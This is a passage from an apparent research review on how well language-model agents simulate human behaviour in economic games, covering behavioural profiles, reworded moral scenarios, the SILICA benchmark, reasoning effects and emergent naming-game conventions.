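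However, the ratio was only 1.22 against uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability. In a game with ten options, that is 10% each, so a ratio of 1.22 corresponds to about 12% for the level-k agents and about 8% for the unprompted ones. GPT-4o without extra instructions therefore did worse than uniform guessing, as did both theories, because this score heavily penalises confident mistakes. Manning and Horton softened the penalty by blending 20% uniform guessing into the predictions of the agents and the equilibrium. With a 5% blend, the ratio of 1.54 rises to 1.95, and with a 30% blend it falls to 1.41.

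The ranking also changes if each model predicts only the single most likely choice. The equilibrium was right for 30.4% of people, the cognitive hierarchy model for 28.5%, the level-k agents for 24.3% and the unprompted agents for 16.8%. The level-k agents were better at spreading probability over several choices, which simulating a population requires. Someone who needed only one best guess would do better with the equilibrium, which doesn't need a language model.

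The method brought a smaller improvement in games about dividing money. The prompts gave each agent numerical levels of self-interest, concern for the total payoff and dislike of inequality, and the researchers tuned these levels on six older games. In eight new three-player games with 494 participants, the average error in predicting the share of people who chose an option fell from 0.259 to 0.206. With prompts about swimming ability, taxidermy and the sitcom *New Girl* instead, the error was 0.264.

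### Profiles taken from earlier behaviour

Manning and Horton had to choose a theory in advance. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, instead searched real people's records for the traits that best improve a simulation. They used three families of games:

- In public-goods games, players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits the whole group.
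- In bargaining games, three players trade chips without knowing what the chips are worth to the others.
- The money-request games and their human data came from Manning and Horton's experiment.

A language model scored each participant's record from 0 to 10 on features taken from the research literature, and cited the evidence for each score. A second model, GPT-5 mini, then simulated games with one of these profiles in each player's prompt. The researchers selected the feature that most improved the simulations in one set of games, and tested it on different participants under different rules. In bargaining, for example, they selected the feature using games with two or three types of chip and tested it on games with four.

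They scored each simulation by

*score = 100 × (R − D) ÷ (R − H)*,

where D is the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human outcomes. R is the distance for an uninformed guess, such as random requests, and H is the typical distance between two resampled sets of human data. A score of 0 is therefore no better than the uninformed guess, while 100 is about as close as another group of people would come. Scores can fall outside this range. In public-goods games, R was 0.2585 and H was 0.0907. The best single feature brought D down to 0.1486, which gives 100 × 0.1099 ÷ 0.1678 = 65.5.

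| Information in the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best of three general persona collections | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two selected features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Every feature the record supports | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The selected feature in public-goods games was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly, for example by contributing nothing. In bargaining it was a tendency to propose large bundles of chips, and in money requests it was sensitivity to payoffs. General descriptions of the same length did clearly worse in all three families, so the gains do not come simply from a longer prompt.

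Fuller profiles did not clearly help. In bargaining games, a single feature worked better than the full profile, and the differences in the other two families of games could be due to chance. Some features, such as how readily a player made promises in public-goods games, made the simulation worse than using no profile. Na and colleagues suggest that extra features may give the model redundant or conflicting guidance, or make the simulated players too alike, but their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

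How much the rules change may matter too. When the researchers repeated the bargaining study with the same mix of two-, three- and four-chip games in both stages, the full profile scored 81.0 and the selected feature 67.8. Some details of past behaviour may help under familiar rules but mislead under new ones.

Profiles from one family of games sometimes helped in another. Public-goods and bargaining profiles improved simulations of money requests. But a money-request profile lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0, and neither public-goods nor money-request profiles made a clear difference in bargaining. Na and colleagues point out that some records contain more detail than others. A public-goods or bargaining record covers a series of decisions and messages, while a money-request record usually contains one number. If that number is the highest safe request, the profile describes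 someone who pays close attention to payoffs, and the model might then have that person contribute nothing to a shared pot.

The money-request score also pools games with different payoffs, which can hide errors in predicting the effect of a particular rule. If people make high requests under one payoff rule and low requests under another, a simulation that reverses the two would match the pooled requests perfectly while being wrong about both rules. When Na and colleagues compared requests separately for each payoff rule, the simulation without a profile did better than the one using the selected feature, with an average distance of 0.271 compared with 0.319.

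This doesn't show that the profile did harm, because the comparison set a single simulated request against the full range of human requests under each rule. That favours a model that always gives a middling answer, much as the scoring in the herders' vote favoured predicting "yes" for everyone. We therefore can't tell from this study whether profiles improve predictions of money requests under a particular payoff rule. The public-goods result is stronger here, because the researchers measured the distance separately for each of 40 game designs.

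### Small changes in wording

A new rule may differ from an old one by only a word or two, such as "may" instead of "must". Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models are unreliable in such cases. Models learn from sequences of text, so they can be expected to generalise to prompts with similar wording, but they are not guaranteed to respond to what the words mean.

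To test this, the researchers took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. These examples show average ratings before and after the change:

| Original behaviour | Changed to | People | GPT-4o mini |
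|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42. This resembles the cipher errors described earlier, in which GPT-4 turned "Annathon" into the more familiar "Annabeth".

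The fall in correlation probably overstates the problem. Nearly all the original scenarios are clearly good or clearly bad, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Many of the reworded scenarios are strange, such as one about closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed much more about them. Familiar wording may also have misled people, who gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", presumably because some read it as "across". Three of the four models date from 2024 or earlier, the fourth is built on one of them, and none is a reasoning model.

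The general argument is also too sweeping. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models can go well beyond familiar wording when answers can be checked, but not that they can do the same for human behaviour. Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no efficient procedure can learn from observations alone to respond as people do to every possible input. If the proof is correct, every model must fail on some inputs, but the proof doesn't show which ones or how often.

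Their practical advice is to validate a model against human responses in every new application. Harding and colleagues, whom they cite, object that researchers who have to collect human data anyway might as well use those data instead of the model's. Manning and Horton's design partly answers this, because people played only 1,500 games and the results apply to 883,320. But it requires a researcher to list the possible rules in advance and try out a random sample of them. A government can't do that with taxes. (Statistical methods for correcting simulated results with a small amount of human data are another possible answer.)

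### The dispute over Centaur

One of the four models was Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues built to predict human behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments, and wrote in 2025 that the model could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". On the reworded scenarios, Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 and the original Llama's at 0.64, so the extra training gave no advantage.

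Schröder and colleagues' evidence against Centaur is weaker than their evidence against the GPT models. Centaur's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The fall in Centaur's agreement with people, from 0.99 to 0.61, was significant, which is enough to refute a claim about "any experiment".

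The Centaur team has since made a more modest case in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), using a larger collection of experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They measured the probability each model assigned to each participant's responses, and expressed differences between models as Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. On tasks absent from its training data, Centaur predicted people better by d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

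This result is compatible with the result on the reworded scenarios, because Centaur can be somewhat better on average across many new tasks and still be no better on 30 unusual ones. The new tasks were also psychology experiments, so they provide little evidence of how well Centaur would predict responses to a tax or a quota.

The rest of the study suggests why skill at solving problems might not carry over to predicting people. Binz and colleagues found that ordinary post-training made models worse at predicting participants, by an average of d = 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pre-trained versions kept improving. Losses were largest on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models pick up people's shortcuts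 and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

Binz and colleagues also found that adding a participant's age, education, questionnaire results and similar details hardly changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. This is compatible with the large gains from behavioural profiles because the two studies tested different things. Na and colleagues described how people had acted in similar games and predicted the outcomes of whole groups, whereas Binz and colleagues mostly added general facts about people and predicted each individual's responses.

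### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Manning and Horton's results suggest that GPT-4o asks for 19 shekels nearly every time partly because it lacks information about how people play and partly because it fails to use information it has. A short description of a level-k thinker was enough to make it play more like people under unfamiliar rules, with no change to its weights. GPT-4o could therefore already work out roughly what such a player would do. But the proportions of each type of player came from the 108 students, so the prompts also supplied information that the model may not have had.

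The same is true of the behavioural profiles. A simulated player's prompt contains a real person's scores for tendencies such as withdrawing after others behave badly. The rise from −1.0 to 65.5 in public-goods games could therefore come from the information in those scores, from better use of what the model had already learned, or from both.

Na and colleagues' tests with a stronger model help to separate these possibilities. With only the rules in its prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 91.6 in bargaining and 57.2 in money requests, compared with 40.5 and 12.2 for GPT-5 mini. The bargaining score is less certain because only 37 of the 48 simulated games produced usable results. Even so, GPT-5.1 seems to have needed much less help from profiles in these two families of games. In public-goods games, it scored −9.3 without a profile and 58.6 with one, so greater capability did not remove the problem there.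 GPT-5.1 has probably learned from its training text the standard finding that people contribute less when others contribute nothing, but it may have failed to apply this when playing one of the people.

A simple experiment could test whether the model lacked information or failed to use what it had. Researchers could add one general sentence to every player's prompt, saying that people tend to contribute less after others contribute less, with no scores from real participants. If this raised the public-goods result nearly as much as the profiles did, the model was failing to use knowledge it had. If the result hardly changed, the model needed information about how much people differ in this respect, which only the participants' records supplied.

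The reworded scenarios need a similar check. GPT-4o mini can presumably explain why releasing rightfully convicted prisoners differs from releasing innocent ones, but Schröder and colleagues did not test this. They could have asked each model to describe what the person did and why before rating the action. This might have improved the ratings, since GPT-4o recognised requests that broke a local custom much more often when answering ordinary questions than when operating a website.

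## Recalling a known experiment or responding to its incentives

Nobody had played Manning and Horton's new games before, so a model had no published results to recall. In a famous experiment, a model could recall the published results instead of responding to the incentives. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer above zero. People often reject offers below about 30, and proposers offer 40 on average.

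Textbooks and papers have repeated these findings for decades. If a simulated responder turns down 20 points, the model may be reproducing how a person reacts to an unfair offer, or it may be repeating a well-known fact about the ultimatum game. Both explanations predict the same rejection in the ordinary game, so a researcher can tell them apart only by changing what the responder stands to gain.

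Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the game theorist's solution to famous games instead of computing an answer. On this account, models play that solution exactly, while people depart from it because their ability to compute is limited. The studies Teo collects don't fit this very well. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the theoretical solution is never to cooperate. Training text contains the theorist's answer, the experimental results and plenty of advice about sharing, and a model could reproduce any of these.

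### Paying responders to refuse

A better test is to change a famous game so that its incentives no longer favour the well-known result. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with SILICA, a benchmark released in August 2026 that covers twelve open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and 9,115 runs. Its five environments are a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a set of bargaining games, the 11–20 request game, and a game in which agents settle on shared names.

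Each environment has an ordinary version, one with a new cover story, one with a new story and different numbers, and one that reverses the incentive. In the reversed prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more in every round. In the reversed ultimatum game, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting the offer.

A responder who wants points should now refuse an offer of 33, because refusing gives 40. A responder who repeats the human cut-off from the ordinary game would reject offers up to about 30 and accept 33. The two differ only on offers between 30 and 40. In Bin Tareaf's original design, the same model played both roles, and seven of nine models never proposed an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, and ran twenty games at each.

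The table shows the thresholds of five models, where a threshold is roughly the highest offer the model still rejected. The best of these is 37 when rejecting pays 40.

| Model | Ordinary game | Rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | no threshold | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |

Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than refusing would have. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, set its threshold where the payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Three models had no threshold in the altered game, including Qwen3-8B, which accepted 10 points every time, although refusing would have earned it 40. The other three kept the same threshold in both versions.

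Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary, but this conclusion depends on only two of the nine offers. The model had no threshold in the ordinary game, so it did start to reject low offers once rejection earned points. It may have recalled the human cut-off, or it may have responded too weakly to the 40-point reward, as Qwen3-14B seems to have done. Raising the reward to 60 points would help to distinguish these explanations, because a remembered cut-off would stay near 30, while one produced by a weak response would probably rise. Counting only one success also seems slightly harsh. Bin Tareaf says that Qwen2.5-7B fell short of the right threshold, but a threshold of 40 should lose no points, since accepting 40 and refusing it earn the same amount.

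A larger gap is that no people played the altered game. Someone who resents an offer of 45 might well refuse it if they would lose only 5 points by doing so, so the human threshold could be above 40. R1-Distill's threshold shows that it responded to the payoffs, but doesn't show that a person would respond the same way.

The reversed prisoner's dilemma gives cleaner evidence of recall. In the ordinary ten-round game, betrayal is safest in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate, and people do betray each other more at the end. In the reversed game, betrayal never benefits the player. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but betrayed the other player in 32% of final rounds. Two other models, of the ten with usable results, also betrayed the other player at the end. This pattern is hard to explain except by a learned association between last rounds and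 betrayal.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers didn't predict any of this behaviour, so a researcher can't rule out recall by asking them.

### Realistic openings and unrealistic endings

In SILICA's public-goods game, four agents each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds, and every point put into the shared pot returns 0.4 points to each of them. An agent therefore loses 0.6 points for each point it contributes, while the group receives 1.6 in total. People typically start by contributing about half of their points and end at about 15%.

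Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching people only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within a margin chosen in advance, 10 percentage points for this game. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one.

Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed exactly the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less, falling from 15% to nothing. The first-round matches are less impressive because a model can match people in that round by always contributing half, which is an obvious middle value. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first round of every run and again in the last.

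A much simpler program, an established model of conditional cooperation, did better. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, but slightly less. If everyone contributes 81% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 48% falls to 39%, then 31%, and reaches 7% in the tenth round. When Bin Tareaf ran the established model in the same game, contributions also fell from 48% to 7%. Researchers developed that model to describe public-goods games, so its success is not very surprising, but it does capture the reaction to other people's behaviour that most of the language models missed.

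The language models did no better in the prisoner's dilemma, where all twelve fell outside the 20% to 50% that Bin Tareaf took as the human range for average cooperation. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in at most 7%. A learning rule from 1995, in which players tend to repeat choices that have worked well, produced cooperation in 42% of rounds, which is within the human range.

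Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also found that contributions stayed flat or rose in a separate experiment, which tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as people tend to, but they didn't cut their contributions when told in the prompt that the current round was the last. Teo concludes that they respond to the general type of game and not to their position in it. SILICA also includes two Qwen 2.5 models, so the two experiments didn't test very different sets of models. The pattern resembles the bargaining results of Shapira and colleagues, in which post-trained models predicted people well in the first round and badly afterwards.

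A more worrying result came from another version of SILICA's game, in which agents could pay one point to take three from someone else. This option to punish raised contributions in the human experiment used for comparison, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allow the comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, which could explain why their contributions didn't rise, but not why any model's fell.

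Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. This suggests that agents reacted to punishment by giving less, though falling contributions may also have provoked more punishment. Either way, an official who used such agents to test fines for overgrazing could conclude that fines make herders less cooperative.

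### Changes of layout and changes of content

SILICA also tests whether small changes to the prompt alter the results. Some change only the presentation, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order or putting the persona in a table. Others change the content, such as giving the agent a selfish personality or adding moral labels to the actions. Changes of presentation had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content in 56 of 111.

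However, the few effects that presentation does have can be very large. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama-3.1's by 40 points, even though the rules, payoffs and wording stayed the same. SILICA has no human data for this change, and people can also be sensitive to the order of options, but such a large swing seems very unlikely in people who understood the game.

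Newer commercial models can be just as sensitive. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each with a strategic persona that aimed to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less when the persona was a descriptive bullet list than when it was a plain paragraph. The largest effect of persona format was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing the format of the history of earlier rounds had little effect on GPT-5.2.

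Sensitivity to content can be appropriate, because a selfish person should cooperate less than a generous one. But a selfish persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, which had both cooperated in every round without it. Real selfish players sometimes cooperate to keep a useful partner, so the models may have acted out a caricature of selfishness.

The boundary between presentation and content is also debatable. SILICA treats an instruction to reason step by step as content, although the instruction adds no information about the game. It lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. If it is counted as presentation, the agents look more fragile than the figure of 8 in 71 suggests.

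### Tests with other models

SILICA includes no frontier models. Its models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Bin Tareaf ran four of them in compressed form and switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill completed only part of the benchmark. Compression is probably the least serious of these limits, because Teo found no systematic difference between 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen 2.5, though that experiment did not include an uncompressed version.

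*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) has the human data that SILICA's altered games lack. Five small open models played for 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with partners who changed. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, but the incentives differed, because cooperating now can encourage a partner to cooperate later only if the two play again.

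People in an earlier experiment responded to this difference, cooperating 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. With changing rather than fixed partners, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. The prompts called the actions "blue" and "yellow" and never named the game, but hiding its identity did not make the models behave like people. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study appears to have used only one 100-round game for each model and condition, and the changing partner was actually an agent without memory. Still, the models fairly clearly failed to reproduce the human drop of nearly 28 points.

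The broadest evidence on frontier models comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 well-known games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

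Unlike the Qwen 2.5 agents, some of these models changed their behaviour sharply in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine but never in round ten. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Neither model matched people, who typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round.

Affonso's comparisons between models are rough. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and played each combination once, whereas the cheaper models also played one another. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected, so its average cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents.

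None of these studies gave a frontier model a famous game with the incentive reversed. Such a model could certainly work out that 40 points are more than 33, but a test would be needed to show whether it uses that calculation when playing the part of a person. Comparing its choices with those of real players would show whether it should use the calculation in that role.

### What reasoning changes

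Reasoning usually makes agents more self-interested, but whether this brings them closer to human behaviour depends on the game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models with and without reasoning. The table shows results from two of its games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The human averages come from the meta-analyses that Affonso and Bin Tareaf use, and the comparison is approximate because the exact rules vary between experiments.

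| Models without → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Thinking | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |
| Human average | 37% | 28% |

In the dictator game, every reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart and came closer to the human average. In the prisoner's dilemma, o1's counterpart was 58 points above the human average, and o1 was 21 points below it. Reasoning thus reduced the models' excessive generosity, but often by too much. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human average in the dictator game, but it gave almost the same share each time, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, whereas some people give nothing and others give half.

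The same change moves models away from people in games where people cooperate a great deal. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a public-goods game in which players could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. People in the original experiment contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The non-reasoning model Llama-3.3-70B came closest to people's contributions, at 18.7, but its ratio of punishment to reward was 0.06, compared with 1.66 for people. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, contributed 12.6 but had a ratio closer to that of people, at 0.88.

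These models are all from early 2025 or before. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) followed the trend a little further by comparing models' and people's judgments of games. Prompting older models to reason step by step brought their judgments closer to both game theory and people's judgments. From o3 to GPT-5, the judgments moved closer to theory but further from people's, and GPT-5 was harder to steer into judging like a novice. So more reasoning may help a model judge more like people if it had been reasoning too little to understand the game, but a stronger model can become less accurate about people as it gets better at the game.

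SILICA's R1-Distill is another example of a model acting rationally but not like a human. It had the best threshold for rejecting offers, but when proposing, it offered only 20 points on average, half the human figure. It also cooperated in 73% of prisoner's-dilemma rounds, which a model that always maximised its payoff would be unlikely to do.

Reasoning models may differ from people for reasons other than giving less random answers. Binz and colleagues studied post-trained models in general and found that a model's most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training than before. If post-training had only made the model more certain, the match would have stayed the same, so the training had also changed which answers the model favoured.

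Reasoning can even make a simulation look more human without changing its result. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for fifteen turns, after which an authority decided anything unresolved. None of the 135 runs with reasoning ended in agreement, and neither did any of the same models' runs without it. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning appeared to bargain realistically. Agents softened their positions in 93% of its runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but none ended in agreement.

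The models were able to agree. When each agent kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs. That rate is unrealistic too, since only about a third of real American negotiations of this kind reach full consensus.

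## Whether populations of models produce new social phenomena

Suppose simulated herders end up taking turns on the north pasture, although no prompt mentioned taking turns. A researcher might conclude that the pattern emerged from the herders' dealings with one another. The researcher might also conclude that it is new, because the model was not reproducing a published account of herders doing so. A bolder conclusion would be that real herders would do the same.

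Each conclusion needs its own test. Cutting off contact between the agents shows whether their interactions mattered. Changing the situation so that the published result no longer fits helps show whether the model was copying it. Only data on people can show what real herders would do.

### The naming game

In the naming game, a group has to settle on a shared name without a leader or a vote. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

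Their standard version has 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter. At every step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains the rules, its score and a record of both players' choices in its last five interactions. It doesn't mention a wider group or any reward for agreement beyond the current pair.

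Two agents choosing at random would match 10% of the time, but by round 15, groups of every model except Llama 2 had settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Different runs settled on different letters, but some letters won much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, this was because they overwhelmingly picked A from the start. In other cases, they had only two letters to choose from, such as Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from half, but 56.3% of the time in their third.

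This preference came from how agents responded to failure. They nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a first mismatch. After two mismatches, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

A small preference like this can decide the outcome for the whole group. If two agents each choose M with probability 0.563, they match on M 32% of the time (0.563²) and on Q 19% of the time (0.437²). Matches on M are about 1.7 times as common as matches on Q, and agents repeat what has just worked, so M's lead tends to grow.

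Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and write that it can arise "even when agents exhibit no bias individually". This is true only when the agents' memories are empty. The 85% and 45% figures measure how a single agent responds to a given history, so the bias is in the individual model, and interaction exposes and amplifies it. Testing one agent on its first choice would miss the bias because the agent has no history yet.

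Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other one. With enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%. Letters that tended to win were also harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

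### The objection that models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. Data leakage means that the training data contain the result that an experiment is meant to discover. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The models recognise the setup as a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice.
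2. They know that the best move after a success is to repeat it.
3. Many of them can predict that the players will converge on one choice.
4. Agents that reproduce this knowledge would behave just like agents that work out a convention among themselves, so the experiment can't tell the two apart.

To support the first three premises, the researchers showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move, but fewer predicted convergence.

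The questions test models' knowledge but not whether that knowledge affects their play. In Bin Tareaf's tests, a model's ability to name an experiment didn't predict its behaviour in that experiment.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents discard other names after a match, so repeating the successful name would be trivial. But the published figures suggest that agents could still switch names. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner who chose M picked M next 94% of the time.

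Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the game wouldn't help much, because models could still recognise its structure. A completely new game would help, but somebody would first have to find out how people behave in it. They call the problem intractable without strict control over the training data. That seems too pessimistic for simple games, since Manning and Horton found out how people behave in a large family of new ones. It may be right for richer social phenomena, which are much harder to invent and to test on people.

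People may also have read about a game before they play it. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### What the reply establishes

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues asked models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time.

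The best move with one partner can be a bad move in a group. GPT-4.1's advice was to "lock in" to the first letter that matched and keep using it for the rest of the game. Suppose Ana and Ben match on Q while Carl and Dee match on M. If all four follow this advice, the group never agrees. The simulated groups did agree, because agents changed letters when they met partners who used a different one.

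They also argue that no textbook specifies whether Q or M should win. They add that a group following a script for keeping its convention wouldn't give it up to a committed minority, let alone unprompted, as the Llama 3.1 groups did.

Together, these points make it very unlikely that the models were replaying a memorised outcome. They could still have learned a rule from their training text, such as "repeat what worked, and otherwise copy your partner". That rule would explain both the agreement and the success of the minorities, because a committed agent never changes and every mismatch pushes its partner towards the minority's letter. But a convention that grows out of a learned rule is still emergent, just as the turn of a flock is emergent even though each starling follows rules it already had.

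Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage may be a more serious problem elsewhere. When they informally questioned models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

### A control that changed the explanation

The SILICA benchmark also includes a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Bin Tareaf found that ten of the twelve models formed conventions, six of them at 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could register one. Full records survive for five of these six, and they show agents matching on the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty interactions. The agents had barely played by then, so they could not have negotiated this choice.

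Bin Tareaf first interpreted the agents as retrieving a convention instead of forming one. However, every agent had received the names in the same order, and the software replaced unreadable answers with the first name. A control experiment gave each agent the names in its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The five models then needed 75 to 129 interactions, but still settled on the same name as before. They evidently shared a preference for a particular letter, but needed some negotiation once the order of the list no longer favoured it for every agent. Qwen2.5-7B took 14 to 24 times as long as before and failed to agree in one run out of three.

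The control supports each side on a different point. Agents do adjust to one another, as Ashery and colleagues maintain. Their experiment shuffled the list for each agent at every interaction, so it never had the flaw that Bin Tareaf found. But Barrie and Törnberg are right to suspect that something the agents share from training can look like a social process. Here, that seems to have been a preference for a letter rather than knowledge of the game. Agents that already prefer the same letter can all choose it without forming a convention.

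SILICA gives less support to the idea that people would behave in the same way. Human groups also form conventions in the naming game, but their tipping points differ from the models'. Bin Tareaf takes 21% to 25% as the human range. Of the seven models with a measurable threshold, two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. One agent is about 4% of a group of 24, so the two models at 20% were within roughly one agent of the human range, while the other five were further off.

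The results also depended on details that shouldn't affect how people behave. Putting the persona in a table cut the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Groups of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never formed a convention with the ordinary persona but always did with a selfish one.

### An audit of other simulations

The naming game is unusually simple, and its designers took care not to hint at the result. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined 42 simulations of collective behaviour and found that most took less care. They propose six principles, whose initials form the name:

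- **Profile:** agents differ in background or personality, and not only in name.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to one another instead of to totals that the researcher supplies.
- **Memory:** agents carry forward what they have experienced.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't tell agents to show the behaviour under study.
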